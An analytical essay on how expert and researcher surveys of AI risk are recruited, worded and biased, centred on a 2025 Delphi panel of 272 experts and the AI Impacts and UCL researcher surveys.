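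Adding a second country improves a panel's accuracy only to the extent that its experts make different mistakes. Suppose a panel has 20 members from each of two countries, and errors within a country have a correlation of 0.2. If errors across countries have the same correlation, the formula for shared errors gives the panel an effective size of 4.5, the same as if all 40 members came from one country. The effective size rises to 5.1 if the correlation across countries is 0.15, and to 8.3 if it is zero.

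Including experts from more countries would plausibly vary a panel's errors on some questions. A panel estimating the damage from AI-enabled phone scams might go badly wrong if all its members live in countries with the same banks, languages and consumer protections. Unemployment forecasts could similarly benefit from people who know labour markets with large informal sectors. It's less clear what a wider range of countries adds on the question of whether a highly capable AI system would resist being shut down. Machine-learning researchers from thirty countries may have read the same papers and attended the same conferences, in which case adding a lawyer or a safety engineer from one of those countries might vary the errors more than adding a researcher from another country.

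Demographic variety could also work by changing how people behave. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people in South East Asia and North America traded in artificial markets after being randomly assigned to ethnically uniform or mixed groups. Everyone had the information needed to work out the correct prices. Group members sat together briefly beforehand but couldn't see each other while trading. *Hidden figures*, which also discusses the experiment, reports that prices fitted true values 58% better in the mixed markets. Traders in mixed groups were less willing to accept inflated offers, which suggests that they relied less on other people's judgement.

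This is decent evidence that mixing can make a group more accurate even when nobody brings in new facts. It supports mixed panels most strongly when members know who else is taking part and respond to each other's judgements. In a one-off online survey, each expert answers alone and usually doesn't know who the others are, so they have no group to be sceptical of.

Organisers often give several reasons for diversity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that different concepts of diversity are supported by different reasons, and that mixing them up leads to unjustified conclusions. For example, a panel may fairly represent the people who bear the risks even though its members all make the same errors.

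## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, from invitation to ranking

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study. They published enough detail about recruitment for readers to follow the process from the first emails to the final rankings and work out how much a different choice of experts might have affected the results.

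### From invitation to third round

The team defined an expert as anyone who knew a lot about the harms AI can cause, or who had worked or published on how to spot, judge or reduce them. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI laboratories, think tanks, safety organisations and government AI agencies, and university posts focused on AI risk or governance. Peer-reviewed papers, policy documents and well-circulated preprints all counted as contributions.

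Of the 272 experts, 269 had the qualifying work experience, 231 had the qualifying research contributions and 228 had both. Only three therefore qualified through research alone, while 41, or 15% of the panel, qualified through experience alone.

This definition favours people who take AI harms seriously, because a software engineer who thinks the dangers are exaggerated is unlikely to spend two years working on them. Other fields have the same problem, and it's hard to see how else to find people who know the subject. But because of this selection, the panel's answers can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

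The team recruited participants through four channels. It emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling). It also posted a public self-nomination form and approached people through professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two channels, through which it invited 826 people. Of these, 163 completed the survey, a response rate of 20%.

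Nobody knows how the 663 invited people who did not reply would have answered. If those who replied put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% on average and the rest would have said 10%, the average for everyone invited would be 12%.

The self-nomination form and the professional networks have no known response rate, and they may have supplied a large part of the panel. If the 163 are among the 272 people who entered, these channels supplied the other 109, or 40%. If "completed" means finishing all three rounds, the 163 are among the 214 people who did so, and these channels supplied the other 51, or 24%.

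Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, each other's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. The form was pre-filled with their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some experts changed their minds. One moved governments and regulators up to "highly responsible" for AI that works worse for some groups, saying that only they can set binding standards. Another kept them at "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that blaming regulators for AI scams is like blaming judges for crime.

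Fifty-eight of the 272 experts left before the study ended. Saeri and colleagues report demographics for the 272 as a group, so their figures don't show whether those who left differed from those who stayed.

### Who joined

Of the 269 experts with a recorded gender, 184 (68%) were men, 71 were women and 14 were recorded as "other". The team recorded a region for only 211 people, of whom 91 were from North America and 76 from Europe, together 79%. Asia had 17, Oceania 15, the Middle East six, Latin America and the Caribbean three, and Africa two. Since the other 61 experts have no recorded region, the true share from North America and Europe could be anywhere from 61% to 84%. The panel covered 37 countries, but its members were spread unevenly among them.

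Of the 227 people whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Twelve worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

The small number of experts from government and frontier companies matters most for the questions about responsibility. The panel gave the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Only 21 of the 227, or 9%, worked for a government or a frontier company, so the panel was mostly researchers judging what other people ought to do. They may well be right, and few people would want AI companies to decide this for themselves. But as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so better data wouldn't settle it.

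Kristin Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, counts 188 co-authors on the paper, many of whom were on the panel. Their affiliations roughly show where the team had contacts. Apart from the five-person core team, at least 16 co-authors list an MIT affiliation, five list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, four list the AI Standards Lab, and four list a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. Referrals tend to produce clusters like these, which make shared errors more likely.

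The experts' industry experience could also have affected their answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists practitioners from financial services and other large companies first among the kinds of experts consulted. The panel rated finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security. People who work in a sector know its weak points, so the two could be connected, but only a breakdown of the answers by employer could show this.

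### What they concluded

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who assigned 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points to levels 1 to 5 would be estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe and an expected severity of 3.45. Each expert did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The team then averaged the results across experts.

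Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. Specialists are people who said they had expertise in that risk.

| Risk | Specialists | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
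|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order of the top five means very little. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. According to Saeri and colleagues, experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

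With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values, fell to 9%. Whether a risk landed above or below 10% should not be given much weight, because the team calls 10% a reference level and says that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The team also kept its description of the mitigations short, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

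The panel also put all 24 risks above 5%, even with mitigations. These include AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and experts found the question confusing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one panellist wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, their lost pay would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well overall.

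An expert thinking about money and one thinking about deaths could therefore both answer 15% and mean different things. This is probably one reason so many risks passed 10%. The team knew about the problem and had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

It's also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only have become associated with them because people are building it into everything. A panellist had raised a similar question about whether to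 count total harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Cybercrime and environmental damage were expensive long before chatbots existed, so the answer could change those figures a lot.

In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding the risks together because the categories overlap. If there were eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the panel never gave an estimate of that kind.

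Neil Thompson, a member of the core team, says in the same release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. That comparison is fair if the probabilities are roughly right. But the paper describes the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, and nobody has shown that these experts' beliefs match how often such events happen.

### Letting experts rate only their own field

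Experts rated severity only for risks in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters varied widely from risk to risk. The largest group was the 163 who declared expertise in AI's lack of transparency, and the smallest was the 34 who declared expertise in environmental harm. On average, each expert declared expertise in about eight risks (2,296 declarations in total), so the groups overlapped considerably and most of their members were not narrow specialists.

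The advantage of this design is that someone who studies the electricity use of data centres doesn't have to guess about bioweapons. The drawback is that people often work on a problem because they think it is serious, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially worried about their own areas.

If specialists rate their own risk higher than other experts would, having only specialists answer raises the figures for small fields more than for large ones. Suppose specialists in each risk put its chance of catastrophe at 12%, while everyone else on the panel would say 4%. When only specialists answer, environmental harm and lack of transparency both get 12%. If all 272 people answered, environmental harm would average 5%, because its specialists make up only an eighth of the panel, and lack of transparency would average 8.8%, because its specialists make up 60%.

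The bias could also run the other way, because specialists may know about safeguards that outsiders don't, and outsiders may get their fears from the news. Without ratings from non-specialists, nobody can tell which effect is larger, and the answer may vary between risks.

Small groups also make the figures less stable. The panel's figure for environmental harm with mitigations is an average of at most 34 answers, so if one person lowered their answer from 75% to 5%, the average would fall from 12% to about 10%. The same change in a group of 163 would move the average by less than half a point. If opinions about environmental harm varied as much as those about the five risks in the table, a 95% interval based on 34 people would be roughly 13 to 20 points wide. Opinions probably vary less when the probabilities are lower, but even an interval half as wide would extend below 10%.

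The experts' comments on environmental harm suggest they had different things in mind too. One expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with good governance. Another, explaining a top concern, described a problem that was already severe before AI and that no one is likely to tackle in the current political situation. Environmental harm's place among the five persistent risks is much less secure than that of dangerous capabilities, which had 120 specialists, though this is not a reason to dismiss environmental harm.

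### How firm is the list of top concerns?

The team also asked people to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts, tied with dangerous capabilities on 21.6%.

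All five were chosen much more often than the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone picked three and the choices were spread evenly. Even so, about 73% of respondents left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts answered this question. But one of the published shares, 21.6%, isn't possible with 272 people, since 58 people would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. All five published shares do fit a group of 213, with 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people choosing each risk. The results probably come from people who finished all three rounds, since there were 214 of them.

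On those counts, weapons and cyberattacks, in first place, is 11 people ahead of dangerous capabilities, in fifth. If six people had switched from the first to the second, dangerous capabilities would have led by 52 to 51. The lead is about five percentage points. If people's choices of the two risks were independent, its standard error is about four points and its 95% interval runs from −3 to +13. The order of the top five is therefore uncertain, even before considering how the panel was recruited.

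The ranking also depends on how the team divided up the risks. Disinformation, which 47 people chose, is closely related to loss of consensus reality, which 46 chose. A single category covering both would have come first unless at least 36 people had chosen both. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap (the team notes that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both), so merging both pairs could have put either one first.

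### Why overreliance came eighth and twentieth

"Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people trusting AI too much, depending on it emotionally, or using it where mistakes are dangerous. It came eighth among top concerns but 20th for severity.

Part of the gap could come from who answered each question. At most 111 self-declared specialists rated the severity of overreliance, while people from every field could name it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field might be more salient. Overreliance is also presumably more familiar to the panel than bioweapons are, since most members will have seen a colleague or student trust a chatbot too much.

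Their other suggestion, which seems more convincing, is that people worry about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, but leaves out lost skills, poorer judgement and loneliness. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" that would be very hard to reverse. The same expert deliberately passed over some likely risks, such as data leaks, believing that people would soon bring them under control. An expert can reasonably prioritise a slow problem that is hard to reverse without expecting it to cause a million deaths.

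By contrast, some of the harms that are easiest to count are small. Another expert mentioned lawyers who submitted court documents containing cases an AI had invented, and estimated that one such mistake could cost $10,000, the border between negligible and minor on the scale. Saeri and colleagues also concede that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the upper thresholds than a gradual social change doing so.

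If the 111 specialists named overreliance as a top concern about as often as everyone else did, the difference in who answered can't explain much of the gap, but if they named it far less often, the scale probably explains less of it.

### Why the team chose domain experts

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that these specialists have no track record of accurate predictions, and that superforecasters often give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes.

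This is a better argument for trusting the ranking than the probabilities. If every expert overstated every risk by the same factor, the ranking by chance of catastrophe would stay the same, but the headline result might not hold. With all the figures halved, only two of the five most severe risks would still reach 10% under business as usual. Specialists in different fields may also exaggerate by different amounts, which would make the ranking less reliable too.

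The team describes its results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. Forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at just 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of them set its threshold at around 800 million deaths, so those numbers aren't directly comparable.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel doesn't perfectly represent the expert population. The ranking is also limited as a guide to action, because the team asked how bad each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. A government with a limited budget might sensibly start with a moderate risk that is cheap to reduce.

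### What a breakdown by group could show

The paper doesn't break down the results by region, gender, employer or recruitment channel. Readers of MIT's *Delphi findings* can sort the answers by risk, severity and scenario, but not by who gave them. The team has put its data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, but nobody seems to have reanalysed it by group. That would require answers linked to demographic details. Publishing those links could threaten the anonymity the experts were promised, because a region column might identify one of the two people from Africa.

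The most useful first step would be to compare the answers of people who volunteered through the open form with those of people the team had invited. If the volunteers gave much higher probabilities, that would be direct evidence of self-selection. Similar answers would leave much less reason to worry about the open form, although the views of the 663 people who were invited and didn't complete the survey would still be unknown. Comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed would similarly test the effect of dropping out.

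Comparing risks using only people who rated both would also help. Environmental harm and dangerous capabilities both got 12% with mitigations, but from largely different groups. The ratings from experts who declared both fields could show whether the tie holds, though there may be very few of these experts.

Breakdowns by region or employer could detect only large differences. For a risk that about a quarter of people name as a top concern, the share among North Americans and Europeans would have to differ from everyone else's by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For people from frontier companies, the difference would have to be about 29 points, because there were only nine of them.

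Smaller differences could still affect the ranking. If experts from outside North America and Europe were ten percentage points more likely to name some risk, raising their share of the panel from 21% to half would add about three points to that risk's score. That is more than the gap between second and fifth place, but slightly less than the gap between first and second.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that future studies could use reweighted sampling to represent different groups better. Reweighting the existing answers would barely improve Africa's representation, because the panel included only two African experts. Each would need to count about 20 times as much as an average panellist to match Africa's share of the world's population.

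## Surveys of different expert populations: field, employer and who replies

The Delphi study drew on people who already worked on AI risk. Two surveys of AI researchers in general seem to disagree about how worried researchers are, but although they reached somewhat different people, their questions differed much more. One asked what worried researchers most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. The other asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the median answer was 5%.

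### How the same people could give both answers

The 5% figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who ran the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The 3% figure comes from a team at University College London, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
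|---|---|---|
| Who got an invitation | Everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal | A random selection of people who had posted AI preprints online between 2020 and early 2024 |
| Date of survey | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Replies | 2,778 from 18,459 working addresses (15%) | 4,260 usable replies from 99,516 invitations (4%) |
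| Question | The probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, whether or not they finished it. Both sets of answers are also old for a fast-moving field. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods posted in October 2025, mentions another wave in 2024 whose results had not yet been published.

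Both figures could be true of the same people, because the risk people name as their main worry is a poor guide to the probability they give extinction, and vice versa. Suppose 100 researchers are all sure AI will spread misinformation, and all put the chance of extinction at 5%. If they find misinformation the more pressing problem, none of them will name extinction as their main worry, but their median probability will still be 5%. Another 100 researchers might each put the chance of extinction at 1% and all name it as their main worry, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

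The two groups' answers look similar when the questions are similar. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues gave people a list of possible harms, and the three that most people picked were disinformation, cybercrime and the use of data without consent. This suggests that the choice of question explains most of the apparent conflict.

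The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team put each of the 3,718 written answers into up to three of about 50 categories. Existential risk was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These five categories add up to 12%, though their combined share is smaller if some answers fell into more than one. That share could be larger than the share for the largest single category, malicious use (10.6%).

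However, not all of these answers are about catastrophes, and merging categories also raises the percentages for competing worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Few researchers named losing control of AI as their main worry under any grouping, but 3% is near the bottom of the plausible range.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for extinction probabilities at all, because they say it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that every policy decision already rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to hear the guesses of people who know the technology. The objection is fair if the probability is the only thing anyone reports. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude from their open-ended question that researchers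 tend to see AI as a "normal technology", since someone who puts a 10% chance on extinction can still worry most about jobs.

Many researchers have both hopes and fears about AI, which a single figure can't show. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

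### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning people different versions of the extinction question. The 1,321 people asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 661 asked about humans' inability to control AI causing it gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. With samples this size, the gap between the means is too large to put down to chance.

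The same survey also asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. When the same people were asked directly about extinction, their average answers ranged from 14% to 19%. One possible reason is that dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people think about the other four. The median was 5% for the five-outcome question and for two of the three direct questions, so the median looks more dependable here than the mean.

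Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. College graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

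AI Impacts doubts that its 5% figure comes from people rounding up tiny numbers, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against rounding up, but it is less convincing against the possibility that many respondents have no settled probability and make one up when surveyed.

### When different groups answer the same question

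Müller and Bostrom asked four communities the same question, which makes the effect of who answers easiest to see. Grace and colleagues' five-outcome question closely resembles theirs. The mean of 9% among conference authors in 2023 is near the 8% that Müller and Bostrom got from the most cited AI researchers, and far below the 24% from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The match may be partly coincidence, since the two surveys defined advanced AI differently and AI Impacts' mean was 14% in 2022.

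For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts expanded the list of venues it recruited from, going from two conferences to five conferences and a journal. Where Grace and colleagues checked, people who had published at the original two conferences held very similar views to the whole sample. Widening the list made little difference, probably because all six venues mainly publish technical AI research. None of them specialises in AI ethics, law or economics, so this comparison can't show what researchers in those fields think.

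The main result also differed little between academia and industry. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both. On the five-outcome question, the median industry researcher gave slightly more probability to good outcomes than the median academic did, but both gave 5% to extremely bad ones.

O'Donovan and colleagues found a few differences between sectors. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to worry most about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment. They were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. With about 50 categories of worry, two or three would differ by chance on average at the usual 5% significance level. The difference on hype is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference on jobs is less certain.

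These researchers' main worries differed more by their beliefs about the technology than by their employer. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 2% worried most about hype and 5% about existential risk and alignment. Among those who did not, the figures were 10% and 1%. A panel balanced between universities and companies could therefore still be lopsided if most members from both sectors thought AGI was inevitable.

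The largest gaps appear when one group consists of people who chose to work on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked safety researchers, academics and people in industry to rate the same nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements, which are shortened here.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
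|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry researchers gave similar ratings throughout. Their 0.3-point gap on whether risks are overstated is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Safety researchers differed greatly from both groups on that statement and on turning AIs off. But they were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives, and industry researchers were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

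The safety researchers' averages seem to come from just seven people, because all nine are whole numbers divided by seven. The industry averages fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. The gap between them and everyone else is too large to be due to chance, even with so few people, but a sample of seven with such similar backgrounds can't show how much safety researchers disagree among themselves.

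The survey paper suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of people less familiar with it.

Reading about safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. In a small test of this, survey participants rated the statements again after reading a short passage, usually about the dangers of advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. That fits the second explanation slightly better, although one short passage is a weak substitute for years of reading.

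Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Panels should favour the first group if thinking about the subject improves people's judgement, but doing so would just select for worry if these researchers thought about it because they were already worried. We can't tell from these surveys which explanation is right.

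### Practitioners and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers some questions taken from surveys of the British public. Only 9% of researchers said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, but both groups chose the same top three harms from a list. Researchers and the public may agree more about which harms matter than about whether AI is worth having. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the British public, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence of real disagreement, although UK-based researchers did not differ much from the rest.

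Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, analysed answers to the same questions from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. They recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, Reddit and other websites, and encouraged people to pass the survey on, so the response rate cannot be known. Among practitioners, 31% favoured allowing companies to train AI on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public.

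Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners could have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data may help their careers. If so, an expert panel on copyright would be judging a practice that benefits its own members. But 64% of practitioners opposed training without consent.

The practitioners' answers fit what O'Donovan and colleagues found in a much larger sample, recruited differently. About one in four of the researchers they surveyed thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

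The public's answers are harder to reconcile. In the British survey that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 37% of people chose a rule requiring explicit permission, and 25% said they didn't know. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% of the public opposed training without consent. The surveys offered different options, and people who find a survey about AI on Reddit may have stronger views than most. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the gap comes from wording or from recruitment.

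Loakman and Lin also removed anyone who claimed to be a practitioner but rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Partly because of this, the number of practitioners fell from 102 to 76. The rule is sensible for catching people who ticked the wrong box, but it relies on self-assessment, so it could also remove modest experts and keep overconfident ones. Loakman and Lin's main comparisons combine academics and industry professionals, so they don't measure differences between employers.

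### Other professions get other questions

Surveys of other professions rarely allow a direct comparison with AI researchers. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the views of 350 foreign-policy experts on AI and the global order in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Their top concerns included labour-market disruption, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them.

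Differences in the survey questions may explain why foreign-policy experts seem more worried about power and computer scientists about misuse. Only 3.9% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named the concentration of power as their main worry. But CFR asked about the global balance of power, which would probably make most people think about governments and companies. AI researchers might have given similar answers to the same questions.

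CFR's summary doesn't report how many people received the survey or how CFR chose them. This matters most for close results. For example, 54% of the 350 experts expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to spread to dozens of states and other actors, while 46% expected it to stay with a few. Even if these experts had been a random sample of foreign-policy experts, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% would run from about 49% to 59%, so it would be unclear which view had majority support.

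Economists may mean something different by "AI risk" than other experts do. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), which introduces a poll of economists, mentions possible extinction, then turns to overvalued shares and the danger of concentrating so much investment in one technology. It says that the largest cloud-computing companies look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026. These financial risks are real, but their probability is not evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control. If an organiser asked a mixed panel to rate "AI risk" without defining it, economists and security researchers could give the same score for different reasons.

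Comparing surveys over time raises a similar problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference in wording could explain part of the apparent rise. A researcher could support slowing a few leading companies and still feel optimistic about faster progress in the rest of the field.

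### Do worried people reply more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts could reach did not take its 2023 survey. A common concern is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond, which would inflate the survey's estimates of risk. AI Impacts accepts that people in AI safety probably do respond more often, and some of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. Researchers who dislike the subject of extinction might also refuse to take part, which would inflate the estimates further.

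The survey could also understate worry if it missed people who are more worried than average. There is some evidence of this. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply gave a median extinction probability of 10% instead of 5%. If they had replied as often as others, the survey would have shown slightly more worry.

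AI Impacts tried to stop people from deciding whether to reply on the basis of the topic. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have worked out more. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, including some known for their concern about AI, and between 8% and 9% of people replied whichever logos they saw. This was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed too, but if the logos had strongly affected the response rate, it would probably have shown up.

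People could still leave after seeing the questions, and about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who left had answered and given less than 5%, that share would fall to 49% and the median would fall to just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, because many of them had probably left before reaching the third page.

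About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a main question answered it. Earlier confusion about dropout seems to have arisen because the organisers gave most questions to only a random fraction of respondents.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Women also replied less often, but they made up about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. The shortage of industry researchers should not have moved the median extinction estimate, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia.

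This check partly supports a complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who had ignored her invitation told the magazine that such surveys probably attract people who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard, and who are therefore more junior. Highly cited researchers did reply less often, but Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. Most of the traits they checked had little connection with people's answers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in the article, doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and a higher response rate would not fix that.

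Money can bring in people who have no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts offered $50 to one test group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. This shows that payment raises the response rate, but to know whether it also makes the answers more representative, one would need to know whether people who replied because of the money answered differently from those who would have replied without it. Another simple test would be to compare the answers of people who replied at once with those of people who needed four reminders.

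In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take part in its survey to say why. Only 12 people responded, out of tens of thousands. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions: one mentioned advocacy for slowing AI, and the other felt that long-term risks were taking attention away from "systemic problems". We can't tell from 12 volunteers how common such reasons are. Even "I don't have time" may partly reflect a person's opinions, since someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

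The best evidence against a large bias comes from AI Impacts' separate analysis of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, such as people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median extinction probability was 5%, the same as the headline figure, so committed campaigners can't be producing that figure. Only 10% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal". Even if all of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too.

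Still, this check has two weaknesses. First, everyone in the low-thought group chose to reply, and those who ignored the email could have different views even if they had thought just as little about the question. Second, although people in this group are the least likely to have replied because they feel strongly about the question, they are a poor source of forecasts. People who have hardly considered a question are the most likely to answer 5% because it sounds suitably small.

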